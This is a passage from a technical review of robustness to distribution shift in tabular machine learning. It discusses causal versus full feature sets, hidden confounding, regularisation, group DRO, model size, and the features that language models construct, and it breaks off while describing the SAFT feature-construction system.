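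The models have since improved, but the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores looks similar. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A constant predictor scores 0.5 whatever the label proportions, so ROC-AUC is more informative than accuracy on a task like Childhood Lead, where almost every method in the original study matched the constant predictor.

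Models with higher ID scores tended to have higher OOD scores, and the typical loss was between 0.003 and 0.060. Loza and colleagues attribute the best OOD scores to higher ID scores rather than smaller gaps. This evidence covers only three tasks. On HELOC, the ID scores were all between 0.70 and 0.74 on the same 278 people, which is too narrow a range to show much of a trend.

*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), a broader benchmark, compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Foundation models did best on small tables with random test splits. They fell behind tuned trees and networks on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on tasks that test on unseen groups, such as new hospitals. The benchmark does not pair ID and OOD scores for the same task, so it cannot show whether foundation models lose more under shift on those tasks or already have lower ID scores.

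The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from very large tables. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) varied the number of training rows from 10,000 to around ten million on eight tasks. Each task had ID and OOD validation and test sets, with the OOD data mostly from a later period. This let them train the same kind of model twice, choosing its settings and stopping point once on ID data and once on OOD data.

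Choosing models on ID or OOD data usually made little difference to OOD performance with smaller training sets, but it mattered from about a million rows on. On three tasks (weather, flight delays and cooking times), neural networks chosen on ID data kept improving in distribution as the training set grew, while their OOD performance got worse. Choosing on OOD data generally avoided the decline but sometimes lowered ID performance. LightGBM showed a milder version of the same effect.

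Model size is part of the explanation. In a sweep of 95,700 networks, larger networks did better on the ID tests, and their advantage grew with more data. On the OOD tests, networks with about 100,000 parameters were already close to the best on most tasks. This is also relevant to TableShift, because five of its tasks have more than a million training rows and Gardner and colleagues chose all settings on ID data.

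Adding training data can also worsen a foundation model's OOD performance. Rubachev and colleagues made the shift more severe by restricting the training data, in one case training on flights from March to December 2020 and testing on flights from 2024. They also gave TabPFN v3.5, released in 2026, labelled examples from the validation period, which was closer to the test conditions. These examples improved its predictions, but its OOD performance still deteriorated as they added more of the unrepresentative training rows. When they used the validation examples only to choose a neural network's settings and decide when to stop training it, its performance was generally more stable and improved more consistently with the extra rows.

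## Causal features against all features on sixteen prediction tasks

An analyst can also seek robustness by using only features that cause the target. If the target is income, for example, the argument is that occupation influences it in much the same way everywhere, while the link between income and spending depends on local habits. A model that uses only causes should then lose less accuracy in a new population. In the linear example, using the cause alone gave the smallest worst-case error when shifts could be arbitrarily large. Real shifts have limits, so it takes data to find out whether the argument holds in practice.

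Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared causal features with all available features on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Fourteen come from TableShift, and the other two concern health care use and poverty. Nastl and Hardt found no task where the causal features gave better predictions in the new population.

### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and, for the intensive-care tasks, the advice of a medical practitioner. A feature counts as causal if it almost certainly influences the target and the reverse is hard to argue. The arguably causal set adds features that may both influence the target and respond to it, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain. Anti-causal features are effects of the target. Their grouping for the Diabetes task, where models predict whether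 a person has a diabetes diagnosis, looks like this:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Education, sex, marital status, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes |
| Also arguably causal (13) | Body mass index, income, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health and others |
| Anti-causal (6) | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, heart disease, health insurance, a recent cholesterol check |
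| Other (2) | State, year of the survey |

Body mass index is only arguably causal because, although obesity raises the risk of diabetes, insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. The training population for this task is white, and the test population is people in all other racial categories.

For every task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on the causal, arguably causal and full feature sets. They used 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task had several training populations, and tried 50 settings for each, for a total of about 42,000 models. They chose settings by ID validation accuracy, then compared the best combinations of ID and OOD accuracy that each feature set achieved. They included the best published TableShift results, which gives the full feature set a slight advantage because those models used all features.

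### Lower accuracy without more robustness

The full feature set had the highest ID and OOD accuracy in all 16 tasks, up to error bars, followed by the arguably causal features and then the causal features. Restricting the features also did not reduce the drop in accuracy under shift. The full set had a significantly smaller drop than the causal set in seven tasks, and its drop was indistinguishable from that of the arguably causal set in 15.

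The causal features often contained too little information to be useful. In seven tasks, models that used them essentially predicted the majority label for everyone. One of these was Hospital Mortality, the only task where the causal features had a smaller gap than the full set.

Models for that task predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The test patients have Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and the training patients have other insurance or none. Only five of the 7,491 features count as causal: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. Models limited to these five predicted survival for nearly everyone, which is about 3.9 points less accurate for the Medicare patients because more of them die. These models lost less accuracy under the shift than the model with all features because they had learned almost nothing about who was at risk, and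 they were less accurate in both populations.

An uninformative model can have high accuracy when one label is rare, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy and reached the same conclusions. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across classes, and a constant predictor always scores 50% on it.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models trained only on these features did no better than a constant predictor in distribution, and in two tasks they did extremely badly under shift. Yet adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks.

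One possible explanation is that accuracy changes only when a person's estimated chance crosses 50%. Suppose a person with neither obesity nor high blood pressure has a 15% chance of diabetes, and each condition independently triples the odds. With one condition the chance is about 35%, so the best prediction is still "no". With both it is about 61%, so the best prediction becomes "yes". An effect of the target can therefore improve accuracy when combined with other features even if it doesn't by itself.

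Nastl and Hardt also tried five training methods that look for causal or invariant relationships. One was invariant risk minimisation, which seeks a representation of the features for which the same classifier is best in every training population. On the eight tasks with suitable data, none of the five beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, so these results did not support the hypothesis either.

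### Why the theory can still be right

The theorems behind the hypothesis assume that the table records every direct cause of the target, that the target depends on those causes in the same way everywhere, and that the features can shift by any amount. Nastl and Hardt argue that typical tables do not meet these assumptions, though they do not dispute the theorems themselves.

The strict causal sets almost certainly leave out causes, such as body mass index in the diabetes set. If obesity is more common in the test population, the chance of diabetes given education, sex, marital status and smoking history will differ there, even if obesity causes diabetes in the same way.

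The arguably causal sets are a fairer test of the theory, but some are too similar to the full set for the comparison to reveal much. They contain 39 of 40 features for Sepsis, 42 of 46 for Hospital Readmission and 6 of 7 for Childhood Lead. The sets differ more for Income (15 of 23) and College Scorecard (34 of 118), and there too the full set did at least as well, up to error bars.

Causal relationships can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which may have improved learning in Tennessee but improved it much less in California.

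Finally, the shifts may have been too mild for causal features to outperform the full set. Nastl and Hardt tested this with synthetic data containing a cause of the target, an effect (the anti-causal feature), a spuriously related feature and hidden common causes. They trained models on 1,000 rows, then shifted one part of the system at a time by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Using all features gave the best OOD accuracy unless the shift affected only the anti-causal feature, and even then the causal feature alone did best only when the shift was strong. Similarly, in the income example, occupation alone beats the full predictor only when s² exceeds 3.

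Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in their sorting of features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Some subsets beat the full set on ASSISTments, the task about students' answers, but none did so significantly on any other task.

The successful ASSISTments subsets all lacked the column that records which skill a question tests, such as rounding. The skill tested is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the only case where dropping a feature helped is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Nastl and Hardt call it an oddity but note that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. A model may have had too few examples of some skills to learn how hard they are. If so, even a causal feature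 can be risky when the training data cover its values poorly.

Some evidence outside these tasks supports the hypothesis. Nastl and Hardt cite work by Nestor and colleagues on intensive-care records from a hospital that changed its computer system. Models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate after the change, but models that used clinical concepts, which experts had built by grouping different measurements of the same bodily quantity, stayed surprisingly accurate. These concepts are constructed features, and they may have helped because they represent the patient's condition rather than the way the hospital recorded it.

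### What causal discovery found

Sorting features by hand is impractical when a program searches thousands of candidates. Causal discovery algorithms are designed to infer causes from data, and Nastl and Hardt ran three of them on the same tasks. The PC algorithm tests which variables are independent given others and builds a causal graph from the results. FCI extends PC to allow for hidden variables. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) looks for sets of features that predict the target the same way in every training population, and returns the features that all such sets share.

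| Algorithm | Tasks with any causes returned | Features returned as causes |
|---|---|---|
| ICP | 1 of 6 | Unemployment: relationship to the head of the household, whether the person worked last week |
| PC | 4 of 14 | Food Stamps: presence and age of children, public health coverage; Income: weekly hours, age, employer insurance, occupation; Unemployment: occupation, whether the person worked last week; Diabetes: high blood pressure |
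| FCI | 1 of 14 | Diabetes: high blood pressure |

Several of these are probably not causes. Nastl and Hardt classify high blood pressure as an effect of diabetes, and not having worked last week as an effect of unemployment. Neither of the two features from ICP is in their causal or arguably causal set. They also tried a newer algorithm on a sample of 1,000 rows, because a related method would have needed about three terabytes of memory to run on the full data. The only feature it identified as a cause of unemployment was being born in South Dakota.

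None of the feature sets from ICP, PC or FCI did better than the arguably causal features. They did poorly partly because the data mix categories and numbers, while standard independence tests are designed for a single type, so Nastl and Hardt had to divide each numerical column into five bins for PC and FCI.

ICP keeps only the features common to every invariant set it finds, so it returns nothing if two of those sets, such as {occupation, age} and {education, hours}, share no features. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) notes that the result is often empty when the training populations are too similar or when a hidden variable influences both the features and the target. The non-linear version is also computationally demanding because it has to test every subset of the features (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues,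 2023, *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*), which means over eight million subsets for the 23 features of the Income task.

In four of the six tasks, however, ICP found no invariant set. This would be expected if some of the target's causes are missing from the table, or if the target depends on its causes differently in different populations. The result does not prove either explanation, because a test on many thousands of rows can reject invariance over differences too small to affect predictions.

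### The reply from hidden confounding

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes Nastl and Hardt's results to hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that influence both the features and the target. If the distribution of a hidden confounder changes between populations, the relation between the causal features and the target changes too. A non-causal feature can then help prediction by indicating the confounder's value.

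Suppose income, in arbitrary units, equals overtime hours plus three times the local wage level, which nobody has recorded. Three training regions have wage levels of 0, 1 and 2 and average overtime of 3, 2 and 1 hours, so their average incomes are 3, 5 and 7. Within a region, each extra hour of overtime adds 1 to income, but across the regions, average income falls by 2 for each extra hour of average overtime.

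A model that uses only hours can't distinguish these two patterns, and it will fail in a fourth region with a wage level of 3. Local rent doesn't influence anyone's income, but if it rises in step with the wage level, a model that uses both hours and rent can learn the correct formula and apply it in the fourth region. In simulations with this structure, Reddy and colleagues found that adding such proxy features reduced error under shift.

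Some of Nastl and Hardt's results fit this explanation. Nastl and Hardt removed features outside the arguably causal sets one at a time to see which mattered for OOD accuracy. For Income, the ones that mattered included marital status, employer insurance and survey year. For Hypertension the state mattered, and for Sepsis the hospital. All of these could carry information about economic conditions or differences between patient groups that the tables do not record directly.

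The direct evidence for hidden confounding is weaker. Reddy and colleagues measured several kinds of shift in eight TableShift tasks and treat finding them together as a sign of hidden confounding. But a change in how the target depends on recorded causes can produce the same combination. Their estimates of conditional shift are also around 2 for seven of the eight tasks, but this measure is a form of mutual information and cannot exceed 1 bit when the target has only two values.

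They also argue that a model should learn relationships specific to each environment. They base this on a formula in which the information a prediction carries about the target equals the information the features carry about it within each environment, minus whatever the prediction leaves unused. The formula does not hold in general. For example, if a feature records only which of two regions a person lives in, and everyone in one region has a high income and nobody in the other does, the feature predicts income perfectly but carries no information about it within either region.

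Their accuracy results are more useful because they include both ID and OOD accuracy for each feature set. The table shows the averages over the eight tasks for two of their five methods.

| Model | Causal, ID → OOD | Arguably causal, ID → OOD | All, ID → OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2 → 69.9 | 84.8 → 76.7 | 85.2 → 77.0 |
| Plain network | 80.5 → 69.7 | 81.9 → 73.8 | 83.6 → 73.3 |

For XGBoost, using all features instead of only the causal ones raises OOD accuracy by 7.1 points. Of this gain, 4.0 points come from higher in-distribution accuracy and 3.1 from a smaller drop under distribution shift. Using the arguably causal features gives almost all of the improvement.

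The network shows a slight trade-off. With the arguably causal features, it is 1.7 points less accurate in distribution than with all features, but about half a point more accurate under shift. These are averages over five randomly chosen settings, without tuning, so the half-point gain under shift means little.

### What a few labelled target rows can add

Kostin and colleagues study when causal knowledge helps in linear regression, given plenty of training data and a small labelled sample from the target population. The analyst starts with several sets of features that might be invariant, uses the training data to train one predictor on each set, and uses the target sample to choose among the predictors.

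Their procedure first trains a separate model on half of the target rows and discards any candidate whose predictions differ too much from that model's. If no candidate is left, it uses the separate model. Otherwise, it combines the remaining candidates using the other half of the target rows and repeatedly drops those that are far from the combination. The first step protects against negative transfer, where using the training data gives worse predictions than using the target rows alone.

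The benefit depends on the margin, meaning how much larger the other candidates' errors in the target population are than the best candidate's. Kostin and colleagues prove that, if the training sample is large enough and the features do not shift too much, the analyst can benefit when

$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log |\mathcal{I}|}{n_Q}$$

Here Δ is the smallest margin, |𝓘| is the number of candidate sets, n_Q is the number of labelled target rows, and ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". They also prove that with a much smaller margin, no procedure can reliably benefit from the best candidate.

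In the income example, one candidate predictor could use occupation alone and the other both features. At s² = 9 their errors are 1.00 and 2.50, a margin of 1.50. At s² = 2 the errors are 1.00 and 0.75, a margin of 0.25, so an analyst would need roughly six times as many target rows to tell which predictor is better. Kostin and colleagues show more generally that large shifts produce large margins in linear causal models. Causal knowledge therefore helps most under large shifts, which may be why it helped so little in Nastl and Hardt's tasks.

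Kostin and colleagues always include the full feature set among the candidates, so causal knowledge gives the analyst more predictors to choose from without ruling out the one that uses all features.

### Markov boundaries and the cost of a missing feature

Under standard assumptions, the features a model needs most to predict a target form the target's Markov boundary, the smallest set that makes all other features redundant. This set contains the target's direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, as well as the target's own direct causes. For income, it might include occupation (a cause), spending (an effect) and family size (another cause of spending). Family size belongs in the set even if it doesn't influence income, because it helps a model estimate income from spending.

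Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, tested how useful the Markov boundary is on 3,450 synthetic regression tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 rows. The training and test data followed the same causal graph, so the results concern ID accuracy, not robustness. Using only the features in the true boundary reduced typical error by 35% for linear ridge regression, 12% for TabPFN and 4% for XGBoost. XGBoost gained little because its boosted trees already ignore many irrelevant columns.

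In ordinary linear regression, the cost of unnecessary columns has an exact form. If the p features in use include the whole boundary, the noise has variance σ² and there are n training rows, the expected error exceeds the minimum by

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n - p - 1}$$

With 1,000 rows, a model with 200 features has an excess error of about 25% of the noise variance, and one with 20 has about 2%. More data reduces this excess error towards zero, but it does not remove the error caused by omitting a feature that belongs to the boundary. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, dropping a needed feature also hurt performance more than adding an unnecessary one, for every model they tested.

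This difference matters because discovery algorithms often miss features. Wan and colleagues ran three of them, and none worked within the computing budget on tables with more than 200 features, where knowing the boundary would help most. One, HITON-MB, found fewer than half of the boundary features on average. The best was Grow-Shrink. On tables with 200 features, its selection beat the full set in 78% of tasks for XGBoost but only 37% for TabPFN. With 40 features, the figures were 49% and 21%.

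### Using a causal graph as a hint

A feature search can use a causal graph as a filter, keeping only the columns marked as causes of the target. In the tasks of Nastl and Hardt, a filter based on the PC algorithm would have left no features in 10 of 14 tasks. For Diabetes, it would have left only high blood pressure, which is probably an effect of diabetes. Even a correct graph would have excluded the anti-causal features, which improved OOD accuracy in all five tasks that had them.

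Using the graph as a hint is safer. For example, the search could try combinations of likely causes first but keep the other columns available. A wrong graph then mainly wastes time, because the search can still find useful features that the graph leaves out.

Wan and colleagues propose a version in which the search minimises

$$\hat{R}(S) + \lambda\,\Omega(S; B)$$

R̂(S) is the prediction error with feature set S, and Ω is a penalty for losing information that the estimated boundary B contains. With λ = 0 the graph has no influence, and with a very large λ it dominates the choice of features. Wan and colleagues have not yet tested this objective. It is also designed for prediction in a single population, so a search for robust features would need a different penalty, for instance one on features whose relation to the target varies between training populations.

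In the income example, a filter that removed spending would stop the search from constructing z, the gap between a person's spending and the amount expected for their occupation. Yet a small weight on z lowers the error unless the shift is very large.

CAFE also uses an estimated causal graph to guide its search. Nastl and Hardt's results give little reason to expect this guidance alone to improve robustness. So the fairest test is to run the same search with and without the graph and compare both ID and OOD scores.

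## Whether regularisation and simpler features explain robustness

A causal graph is only one possible reason a feature search might produce robust models. The search may also regularise more strongly than other methods, limiting how closely the model fits the training data, or it may construct fewer and simpler features. Malarkkan and colleagues deny that CAFE's robustness comes from underfitting or reduced expressivity. These two explanations need different evidence, because reduced expressivity may not change the ID score.

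### A smaller feature set with the same in-distribution score

A variant of the income example shows the difference. Income is still Y = X1 + e, where X1 is the typical income in a person's occupation and e has variance 1. The second feature is now R, a measure of local rents, instead of spending. R equals X1 for everyone in the training population, but in a new population R = X1 + d, where d is independent noise with variance 4.

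If a linear model uses both columns, only the sum of their weights affects its training error. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, divides the weight equally between them. A small penalty gives weights of about 0.5 each, and a much larger one gives 0.25 each.

| Predictor | Error in training | Error in the new population |
|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5·X1 + 0.5·R | 1.00 | 2.00 |
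| 0.25·X1 + 0.25·R | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| R alone | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The predictor with weights of 0.25 loses less under shift than the one with weights of 0.5 because it underfits, as its higher training error shows. A model that uses only X1 is less expressive than one that uses both columns, but it loses nothing in distribution and is completely stable. A model that uses only R is just as limited and does far worse in the new population, so using fewer features does not by itself make a model robust.

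If reduced expressivity explains a method's robustness, a simple cap on the number of features might work as well as an elaborate search. The explanation could therefore matter even to users who care only about good predictions.

### Four tests

A robust method probably underfits if its ID score is well below that of a tuned ordinary method and close to that of a constant predictor. The ordinary method should get as many tuning trials as the robust one, because a poorly tuned baseline can also have a low ID score, which would hide the underfitting.

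Varying the regularisation of the ordinary method gives a pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores at each setting, and these pairs trace a curve. A robust method that lies on the curve does no better than an ordinary method with more regularisation.

In the original example with spending, the full predictor is X1 + 0.5·z. Multiplying both of its weights by a factor c is a simple form of regularisation. The error is then 2 − 3c + 1.5c² in training and 2 − 3c + 3.5c² after the shift to s² = 9. At c = 0.42, the training error is 1.00, the same as for X1 alone, and the error under shift is 1.36, about the lowest that any c gives. X1 alone has an error of 1.00 under shift, so shrinking the weights accounts for the improvement from 2.50 to 1.36, but not for the further improvement to 1.00.

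The result depends on the kind of regularisation. Strengthening a penalty that applies only to the weight of z would lead to the model that uses X1 alone, so that model would lie on the curve. An analyst should therefore vary several settings, such as tree depth and the number of training rounds.

**A robust search and its rival should be compared using the same limits on the number and depth of constructed features.** Depth is the number of nested operators, so log(hours) has depth one and log(hours)/age has depth two. If the robust search constructs 10 features of depth one and the rival constructs 50 of depth four, the rival should be rerun with a limit of 10 features and depth one. If its OOD score then matches the robust search's, the limits are enough to explain the original difference in scores. If its score is still lower, the choice of features probably matters as well.

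Some searches penalise long or deeply nested features. To test whether this penalty explains robustness, an analyst can switch it off, retune the other settings and measure the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores again over several random seeds. If the OOD score falls and the ID score stays the same, the penalty was improving robustness without lowering the ID score. If the OOD score falls and the ID score rises, the penalty was improving robustness but lowering the ID score. If neither score changes, the robustness comes from something else.

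### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst known group, shows why it is useful to vary regularisation separately from the method. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on three datasets in which a shortcut works for most training examples but fails in small groups:

- Waterbirds has photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
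- CelebA has photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one implies or contradicts the other. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, so pairs that contain them without contradicting each other are harder.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy in the group where it does worst. It is also the lowest accuracy the model could have in any population that mixes the same groups in different proportions. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, both on test data.

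| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
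| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8% / 66.0% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. The networks fitted nearly every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in every group. A model with zero loss in every group is already optimal for both ordinary training and group DRO. The small groups did badly only on new examples. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO helped there even though the ordinary and group DRO networks both fitted the training data perfectly.

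A strong weight penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, so the network makes some training errors. In ordinary training, these errors can fall on the small groups, which hardly affect the average. Group DRO prevents this, and because regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, accuracy on the small groups is then high on new examples too.

Regularisation alone does not explain the robustness, because on both image datasets it lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training and raised it under group DRO. Comparing only a standard network under ordinary training with a regularised network under group DRO would not have shown this.

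The greater robustness did come with lower average accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods over a wider range of settings, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 27.7 points higher on Waterbirds, 41.1 on CelebA and 11.3 on MultiNLI, while its average accuracy was 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points lower. Many users would accept that trade-off, but these results depend on knowing the relevant groups and having examples of them in the training data. Group DRO gained almost nothing in TableShift, where the training data contained no examples from the test populations.

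### Whether larger models are less robust

Extra capacity might make networks less robust if regularisation can make them more so. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CelebA, giving every group the same total weight (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, 2020). Worst-group error was 25.6% in the narrowest network and above 60% in networks wide enough to fit all the training data, although these wider networks had lower average error.

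They attribute this to large models' tendency to fit the data in whatever way requires the least memorising. Suppose the background predicts the type of bird in 90% of 1,000 training photographs, and the bird's outline predicts it in 80% of each group. A large model has to memorise 100 exceptions if it relies on the background and 200 if it relies on the outline, so it uses the background. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions. When training gives each group equal weight, the background is right for only half of the weighted data and the outline for 80%, so the small model uses the outline.

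Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues support this account. Large models did worse on the worst group only when the data had both a strong shortcut and groups of unequal size. Under those conditions, their worst-group error was about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise, or made the groups equal in size, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

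Later studies found that larger models often help. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, used ordinary training without group weights, as is usual when nobody has recorded the groups. Increasing model size never lowered worst-group performance in their setups and sometimes raised it.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters. Larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy when the classes in the training data were suitably balanced. The improvement was up to 12 points for models that fitted the training data perfectly and up to 40 points for those that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable kind, larger models had similar or lower worst-group accuracy than smaller ones.

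The type of model also matters. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) studies classifiers that learn what examples of each class look like and then choose the class that best fits a new example. On satellite images and online comments, larger versions were more accurate both in and out of distribution. But on tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, a smaller model was significantly more accurate than one 5.5 times its size, probably because the larger one overfitted the limited training data. In Rubachev and colleagues' results for large tables, larger networks kept improving in distribution but gained little out of distribution.

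Even in linear models, more regularisation can make predictions worse under shift. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that the best ridge penalty under shift can be negative, which makes the weights larger than those of an unpenalised fit. In the original income example, s² might fall from 1 to 0.25 if people in the new population save and borrow less. The best weight on z then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so shrinking the fitted weight of 0.5 towards zero makes the predictions worse.

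### Simpler parts of the input

Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, ask which parts of the input can shift without doing much damage. In their theory the target is f(A) + g(B) plus noise, where f comes from a simpler class of functions than g. They assume pure covariate shift. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a small noise term, their bound is roughly

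$$\text{excess error under shift} \;\lesssim\; \nu_{AB}\,\big(r_f + r_g^2\big) + \nu_B\, r_g$$

Here r_f and r_g are the errors expected in learning f and g from the training rows. ν_AB is the largest factor by which any combination of A and B becomes more common after the shift, and ν_B is the same factor for B alone.

Suppose r_f is 0.001, r_g is 0.05 and only A shifts, so that ν_AB is 20 and ν_B is 1. The bound is then 20 × 0.0035 + 0.05 = 0.12, while the standard bound multiplies the whole error by 20 and gives 1.02. A large shift in A does little damage because the model has learned f accurately. The same shift would do much more damage if f were as hard to learn as g.

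For their experiments, Simchowitz and colleagues use a definition of simplicity that works for neural networks. To compare two features, they take two comparable prediction tasks, each involving one of the features, and measure a model's error on held-out data without distribution shift. The feature whose task has the lower error is the simpler one.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned from 1,000 demonstrations to push an object to a target. By the paper's definition, the object's mass was simpler than the damping in the robot's joints. Making the masses more varied lowered the arm's success rate less than making the damping more varied. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell less when the mix of backgrounds changed than when the mix of birds changed. That comparison is less clean, because the type of bird is also the label, so changing the mix of birds causes label shift. In most of the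 paper's experiments, the definition correctly predicted which shifts would do less damage.

Simple features can still make a model less robust if it relies on them instead of more complex features that would have transferred better. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports experiments in which a feature such as the opacity of a watermark predicted the label in most training images. When this shortcut was simple, models relied on it almost exclusively, and accuracy fell steeply in the groups where it did not predict the label.

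*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a preference for simple models leads to good OOD predictions when the true model is the simplest one consistent with the training data. That condition probably fails in the watermark example, because a watermark is easier to recognise than a smile.

### Simple operators in constructed features

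Language models tend to construct simple features. Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, gave four language models a list of 21 operators and asked for 20 new features at a time. Simple operators do basic arithmetic, such as adding two columns, while complex ones group or combine rows and then calculate a value for each group. The models proposed 27,000 features across 27 classification datasets.

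GPT-4o-mini used multiplication for 32% of its features, and five operators made up 94% of its choices. OpenFE most often used a complex operator that ranks rows within a group, and it took ten operators to cover 90% of its choices. The table shows how the new features changed the ROC-AUC of boosted trees.

| Source of the features | Datasets improved | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFE | 21 of 27 | +0.64% |
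| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 27 | +0.17% |
| Mistral 7B | 14 of 27 | +0.16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 of 27 | −0.51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 of 27 | −1.16% |

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the strongest preference for simple operators and the worst results. But four models are too few to establish that this preference caused the poor results, and Küken and colleagues found that no particular type of operator accounted for the largest gains and losses. They used cross-validation within each dataset, so the results cover only ID performance. They also kept a feature only if it improved the validation score. The harmful features had therefore passed validation and then failed on test data, so simple operators evidently did not prevent overfitting.

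Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ML Teaming*, found the same preference for simple operators in the larger GPT-4o, where 19.9% of operators were complex. Prompts that asked for more variety raised this to 37.6%. They counted logarithms and exponentials as complex, so their percentages cannot be compared with those of Küken and colleagues. They saw no evidence that simple operators lower performance. On one regression dataset, GPT-4o's features scored 0.72, compared with 0.63 for a search without a language model that used simple and complex operators about equally.

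The search method can also change the mix of operators. *LLM-FE* (2025) reports that grouping operators became far more common when an evolutionary search repeatedly refined a language model's proposals. These studies mostly cover models from 2024, and newer models may propose a different mix.

The third test has a further problem, because features of the same size can differ in complexity. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that counting symbols does not distinguish x₁ × x₂ from sin(sin(x)). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* (2024) also notes that limiting size often does little to prevent overfitting.

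Zhang and colleagues penalise curvature instead. Their method mixes pairs of training rows with similar targets and compares the prediction for the mixture with the same mixture of the two predictions:

$$\big[\lambda f(x_i) + (1-\lambda) f(x_j) - f(\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j)\big]^2$$

For f(x) = x² and an equal mixture of 1 and 3, which is 2, the average of the predictions is 5 and the prediction for the mixture is 4, so the penalty is 1. For a linear function, the penalty is always 0. On 58 regression datasets, most with only 100 training rows, this penalty was more effective against overfitting than other measures of complexity. The test rows came from the same datasets, without a deliberate shift.

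A penalty on curvature may not help under larger shifts. The spending feature z = X2 − X1 is linear, so the penalty would be zero for the fragile predictor X1 + 0.5·z. In the example where Y = X², the penalty would discourage use of the constructed feature X², even though that feature removed the trade-off.

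## SAFT and CAFE: two systems that construct features for shifted data

An ordinary feature search doesn't favor features that will also work on shifted data. SAFT and CAFE, which share several authors, both try to. SAFT looks for a feature set whose close variants also score well, and CAFE steers its search towards features that appear to cause the target.

### How SAFT constructs features

SAFT turns the choice between separate feature sets into a search through a continuous space. It has four steps:

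1. Three reinforcement-learning agents pick a feature, an operator and a second feature, and add the result to the table. Their reward is the improvement in the downstream score. Gong and colleagues use the same kind of collector for ELLM-FT. With 512 episodes of ten steps, SAFT records 5,120 feature sets with their scores and keeps the best 5,000.
2. One neural network, the encoder, turns each feature set into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second network, the evaluator, predicts the score from the embedding, and a decoder reconstructs the features from it.
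3. Starting from the embeddings of the best recorded sets, SAFT moves in the direction that raises the predicted score. If E is the embedding, ω the evaluator and η the step size, each step replaces E with E + η·∂ω/∂E.
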